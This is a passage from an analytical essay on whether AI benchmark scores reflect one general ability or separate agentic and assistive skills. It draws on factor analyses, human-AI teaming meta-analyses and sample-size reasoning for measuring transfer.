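Real scores look much more like the second case. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard in July 2026, using the 96 model configurations with scores on all of them. A configuration is one model at one reasoning setting, so some models appear several times. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component explained 79.4% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

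Epoch's own figure is lower, at about half. Epoch fills the many gaps in its table with estimates based on the scores of similar models, and the table covers a more varied set of tests. In a separate comparison, Epoch found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as another coding test would.

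The second component in Epoch's analysis is weaker than the first, and only borderline significant when compared with random data. Models score higher on it if they do well on tests of operating a computer, doing office work or building factories in a video game, and lower if they do well on tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

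Because this component is uncorrelated with the first, it describes relative strengths. A Claude model could be better at mathematics than most of its rivals and still score high here if it was even further ahead on agentic tasks. Mathematics would then lag behind agency only in the relative sense used for the invented bug-fixing model. The component shows that one developer's emphasis can affect the scores, but mathematics is not one of the human-facing skills.

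### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch describes two worlds that could both produce scores like these. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability, which improves everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that do many things and developers do the work needed to provide them.

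The distinction matters to anyone who hopes to advance assistance alone. Work on explanation would also make better agents if the link between the two sets of skills were fully deep, but not if it were fully contingent.

It is hard to tell from a correlation whether two skills depend on each other or merely improve over the same period. Suppose a company has one team working on explanation and another on bug-fixing, and each team raises its own score by ten points a year without helping the other. Across five yearly releases, the two scores would correlate perfectly. But if the company closed the explanation team, the bug-fixing score would still rise by ten points a year.

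Epoch sees the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding without investing similarly in advanced mathematics, and its models were not exceptional at mathematics. Epoch considers developers' spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though it concedes that such training might also generalise well.

Newer models are better at nearly everything, so removing the effect of time can give a clearer answer. Zhu estimated how much of each benchmark's scores the release date could explain and analysed what was left. In a version that considers only variation the benchmarks share, the leading factor's portion fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The margin of error runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, so even the direction of the change is uncertain. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, made a similar correction with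 19 models and five benchmarks, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%.

Among models released at about the same time, those that do well on one test still tend to do well on the others. We would expect this in a deep world, but it could also happen because developers with more money and computing power than their competitors can invest in every skill at once.

Krakauer argues that the pattern is weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven released over the following months, and 64% among four released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. One would expect this decline if developers had begun to specialise, but four models are too few to establish it, as Krakauer acknowledges.

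His other sign of specialisation is weaker than it looks. After he removed the first component, seven of the ten remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this to mean that the general ability hides trade-offs between more specific ones. But the first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is close to subtracting each model's average. Each model's remaining scores then sum to roughly zero, and five quantities of similar spread that sum to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, whether or not the models have specialised. Only the pattern of individual correlations is informative, such as the positive one that remained between competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

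### How separate agentic skill is

The number of abilities an analysis finds depends partly on its rules. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an early study of 29 models, which identified three abilities. The largest explained 33% of the shared variation.

Zhu set a stricter rule in advance, which counts a factor only if it is larger than random data of the same shape would produce. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid work or multi-step tool use, and Zhu tested whether they form a separate factor. They did not, because only one factor met the rule. When Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, the four benchmarks did group together, but the three factors correlated strongly with one another.

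A prediction test had a slightly different result. Zhu hid each work-like benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the others explained 77% of the variation and three factors explained 81%, a small gain for adding two more abilities. Three factors reliably did better with the best-fitting prediction methods, but did worse with methods based on decision trees.

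In September 2026, researchers extended Epoch's index to four abilities and found that one was agentic, defined mainly by benchmarks with long tasks. The four-ability version predicted held-out scores better than a single index did. But only 6% of its table of scores was filled in, and the results depended on assumptions the researchers added, such as an expectation that each release in a model family improves on the last. Without them, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities.

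A partly separate agentic skill therefore appears in three analyses, but the statistical evidence is weak in each, and two of them use much of the same data. The skill is probably real, since developers do train specifically for long tasks, but it is small compared with what the benchmarks have in common.

### Where the human-facing skills fall

A separate agentic ability would strengthen the case for advancing assistance separately only if the human-facing skills fell outside that ability. No benchmark in Zhu's set tests those skills directly, but a few come close. The figures below are their loadings in the three-factor version, which show how strongly each benchmark is associated with the agentic factor and with the academic-knowledge factor after accounting for the other factors.

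| Benchmark | What it tests | Agentic factor | Academic factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | Completing tasks in a terminal | 1.01 | −0.12 |
| GDPval | Quality of professional work | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| AA-Omniscience | Broad knowledge, with a penalty for made-up answers | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| τ³-Banking | Multi-step banking requests | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| τ²-Bench | Using tools while dealing with a user | 0.50 | 0.31 |
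| IFBench | Following instructions | −0.13 | 0.86 |

Of the tests considered here, AA-Omniscience comes closest to measuring calibration, because a model does better by declining to answer when it does not know. Its scores group with those on the terminal tasks, whereas they should be separate if skills split into those for helping people and those for working alone. This fits the earlier argument that an agent needs to know when it is likely to be wrong. But the test also rewards knowledge itself, so it is not a pure measure of calibration.

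Instruction-following, which people working with a model presumably value, goes with academic knowledge instead. τ²-Bench, in which the agent interacts with a simulated user, has the lowest agentic loading of the four work-like tests. This could be a sign that conversation is partly a separate skill, but the margin of error on that loading runs from 0.10 to 0.78, so it could also be noise.

Calibration looked more separate in an older analysis, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether safety benchmarks measured anything beyond general capability. The researchers took the first principal component of 26 chat models' scores on twelve capability benchmarks and correlated it with the models' scores on the safety benchmarks. They counted correlations under 40% as low; the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

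The correlation between models' calibration errors and their accuracy on the same test depended on the measure of error. The size of the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, had a correlation of 95.5%.

The Brier score is so different because it adds two things together:

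Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

averaged over the levels of confidence that the model states. A model that is right 90% of the time and always says 80% scores 0.01 + 0.09, or 0.10. A model that is right 60% of the time and always says 60% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0 + 0.24. Lower is better, so the less honest model wins because it knows more.

A developer could therefore have improved calibration in the narrow sense without making a model more capable. But the second term, which shrinks as a model's discrimination improves, was closely related to ability.

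Votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models, also correlated with general capability at 62.1%, nearly as much as capability tests did with one another. All the models in the study are long obsolete, so these results are not a guide to current systems, but they show why a benchmark based on what users like would not have steered developers away from general capability.

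None of the benchmarks with the largest weights in Epoch's two components involves a person working with the model. The closest in Epoch's wider collection may be the test described in Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, in which users ask for a web application and vote for one of two results. Users judge the product, but they do not steer the work, correct it halfway or use what they know to improve it. So nearly everything in these analyses concerns *U*, the rate at which models succeed unsupervised, and they provide little evidence about *A*, the rate at which people succeed with a model's help.

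### When people join in

Experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together are better evidence on *A*. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of them. Such analyses compare tasks with different scoring by using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If programmers fix an average of 50 bugs a month with a standard deviation of 10, and programmers with AI fix an average of 55, *g* is 0.5.

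In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reported a second analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, in which AI agents did almost all the searching, reading and extraction. It covers 420 papers on generative AI and has almost no overlap with the earlier set.

| | 2024 analysis, mostly older kinds of AI | 2026 analysis, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
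| People with AI, compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Both times, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the stronger of the two working alone. Switching to far more capable systems did not visibly increase the benefit to people or close the shortfall. The range of error on the newer shortfall, −0.52 to −0.18, includes the older figure, so these results don't show that the shortfall has grown. The comparison also makes the teams look slightly worse than they are, because the higher of two noisy averages tends to overstate the better performer. With 50 participants in each group and two equally good performers, this would account for about 0.08 of the shortfall.

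The evidence behind the first row is incomplete, because only 171 of the 1,955 results (about 9%) include a score for the AI working alone. Benchmark makers generally measure *U* but not *A*, and researchers who run experiments with people generally do the opposite.

### How much of a better model reaches its user

According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the 2024 analysis found that teams of a person and an AI outperformed the better of the two working alone by 0.46 when the person was stronger, and fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. The 2026 analysis found that people gained more over working alone when the AI was stronger. These findings are compatible because a stronger model improves the performance of the person using it, but by less than its own performance improves.

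The formula used earlier for persuasive explanations shows why. If a person follows the model on a fixed share *f* of yes-or-no questions, whether it is right or wrong, each point of accuracy the model gains adds only 2*f* − 1 points to hers. When the model improves from 70% to 90%, she gains 12 points if she follows it 80% of the time and 4 points if she follows it 60% of the time. She gets the whole improvement only if she always follows the model, in which case she adds nothing to what it would do alone.

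*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also describes an experiment in which doctors gained little from access to a model that outperformed them. Those who could use OpenAI's GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those who could not. The model alone scored 92%.

As models overtake people on more tasks, this pattern makes it harder for assistance to stay ahead. If people are stronger on 60% of tasks and the 2024 averages apply, teams beat the better of the person and the model by 0.06 on average (0.6 × 0.46 − 0.4 × 0.54). If people are stronger on only 30% of tasks, teams fall short by 0.24, even if the models are no worse at helping. The averages would also shift, so the calculation shows only the direction of the change, not its size.

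*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) found signs of the same thing in medical cases, where strong AI could suppress the involvement of the person making the final decision. When this happens, the person relies too much on the system, has fewer chances to correct it, and their knowledge is wasted. The paper concludes that improving the AI's accuracy does not guarantee better joint results.

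On some tasks, however, *A* has stayed above *U* with fairly recent models. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) compared groups on a creative search task. Groups of people and AI agents scored 87.8 on average, against 65.3 for groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents and 64.1 for groups of GPT 5.1 agents. Groups that mixed the two models scored only 72.8, so the people contributed more than variety. The difference was modest relative to the spread of scores.

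In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI help, compared with working alone, when the AI explained itself. But the analysis reports this only for the comparison with unaided people, so the objection Bansal and colleagues raised to early studies of explanations applies here too.

The other pattern is that teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job. This held whether teams were compared with the person alone or with the better of the person and the AI working alone. Dividing the job this way requires the AI to do its part competently by itself. In the checkout case, the programmer might decide the refund policy while the model finds the fault, so she would want a model that monitors itself and recovers from errors well. If the division of labour caused the better results, some of the best assistance depends on autonomy skills.

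The association may not be causal. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory because experiments that divide the work also differ in other ways. They checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage of the automated process. Because the papers had to be peer-reviewed, most of the experiments must also have used models well behind the current ones.

The experiments may also underestimate how well people can work with AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) responds to the earlier analysis by arguing that studies should let people learn how to work with an AI and test whether they do. A participant who uses a system for 20 minutes has little chance to learn where it goes wrong, unlike a programmer who uses the same agent every day for a year. If the shortfall shrinks with practice, part of the growth in *A* comes from the users rather than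 from changes to the model.

The experiments are evidence against the two rates always rising together. *U* can rise a lot while *A* hardly changes, as happened with the doctors. This supports the claim that something other than general ability limits assistance, and a developer might be able to fix it separately. In these experiments, however, assistance lags behind autonomy.

### Training for one and measuring both

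Models from different companies differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show transfer. A training experiment can show it by comparing a changed copy of a model with an unchanged one. The table lists what four of the training experiments described earlier measured.

| Experiment | What the training rewarded | Measured with people | Measured with the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
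| Shu and colleagues | Hints that lead people to correct decisions | 63.7% correct, against 55.1% with hints from the next best copy | Not reported |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Correct solutions that a small verifier finds convincing | Solutions as easy to judge as the starting model's | About half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone |
| Hathidara | Accurate confidence, with task success rewarded too | No people took part | Success flat on household tasks, up from 15% to 26% on text adventures |
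| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | Useful, answerable questions | Simulated users only | Not tested, because a separate agent wrote the code |

None of these studies measured both *A* and *U* in full. Kirchner and colleagues came closest, and their result is the clearest sign that the two do not always improve together. But their contractors only judged finished solutions, so the experiment measured how well people could check the model's work, not how much they could achieve with it. Kim and Lee's translator suggests that a developer can avoid the trade-off between *A* and *U*.

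Evidence on whether training for long autonomous work also makes models better assistants comes mostly from companies describing their own products. Thinking Machines Lab reported better instruction-following after such training, while Anthropic's early testers were less sure of the benefits when they used Mythos Preview hands-on. Neither company ran a controlled comparison in which people used the same model before and after the training. The two accounts also concern different qualities, since a model can follow instructions better and still be too slow to work with interactively.

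The missing measurements would not be hard to make. In the invented example, a year's work on explanation raised assisted success from 60% to 72% and unsupervised success from 40% to 43%, so a quarter of the gain carried over. The number of tasks a researcher needs to detect such a change, for each of the two copies, is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold. The assisted gain would need about 240 tasks per copy and the unsupervised gain about 4,200, because a 3-point change is much harder to see than a 12-point one. Running both copies on the same tasks would bring the numbers down.

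A benchmark with a few hundred tasks, which is a common size, would therefore usually miss a transfer effect this small, and a researcher could report "no change in unsupervised performance" in good faith. But the 8,400 unsupervised runs would need no participants, whereas the assisted tasks, at half an hour each, would take 240 hours of people's time for the two copies.

Shu and colleagues could still measure how well the models detect AI-written posts on their own, without recruiting anybody. They could ask the four trained copies and the untrained original whether a person or an AI model wrote each of the same few thousand Reddit posts. If the copy trained to help people did better than the original, that would be direct evidence of transfer. If it did not, its 8.6-point advantage in helping people would have come without any improvement in its own ability at the task.
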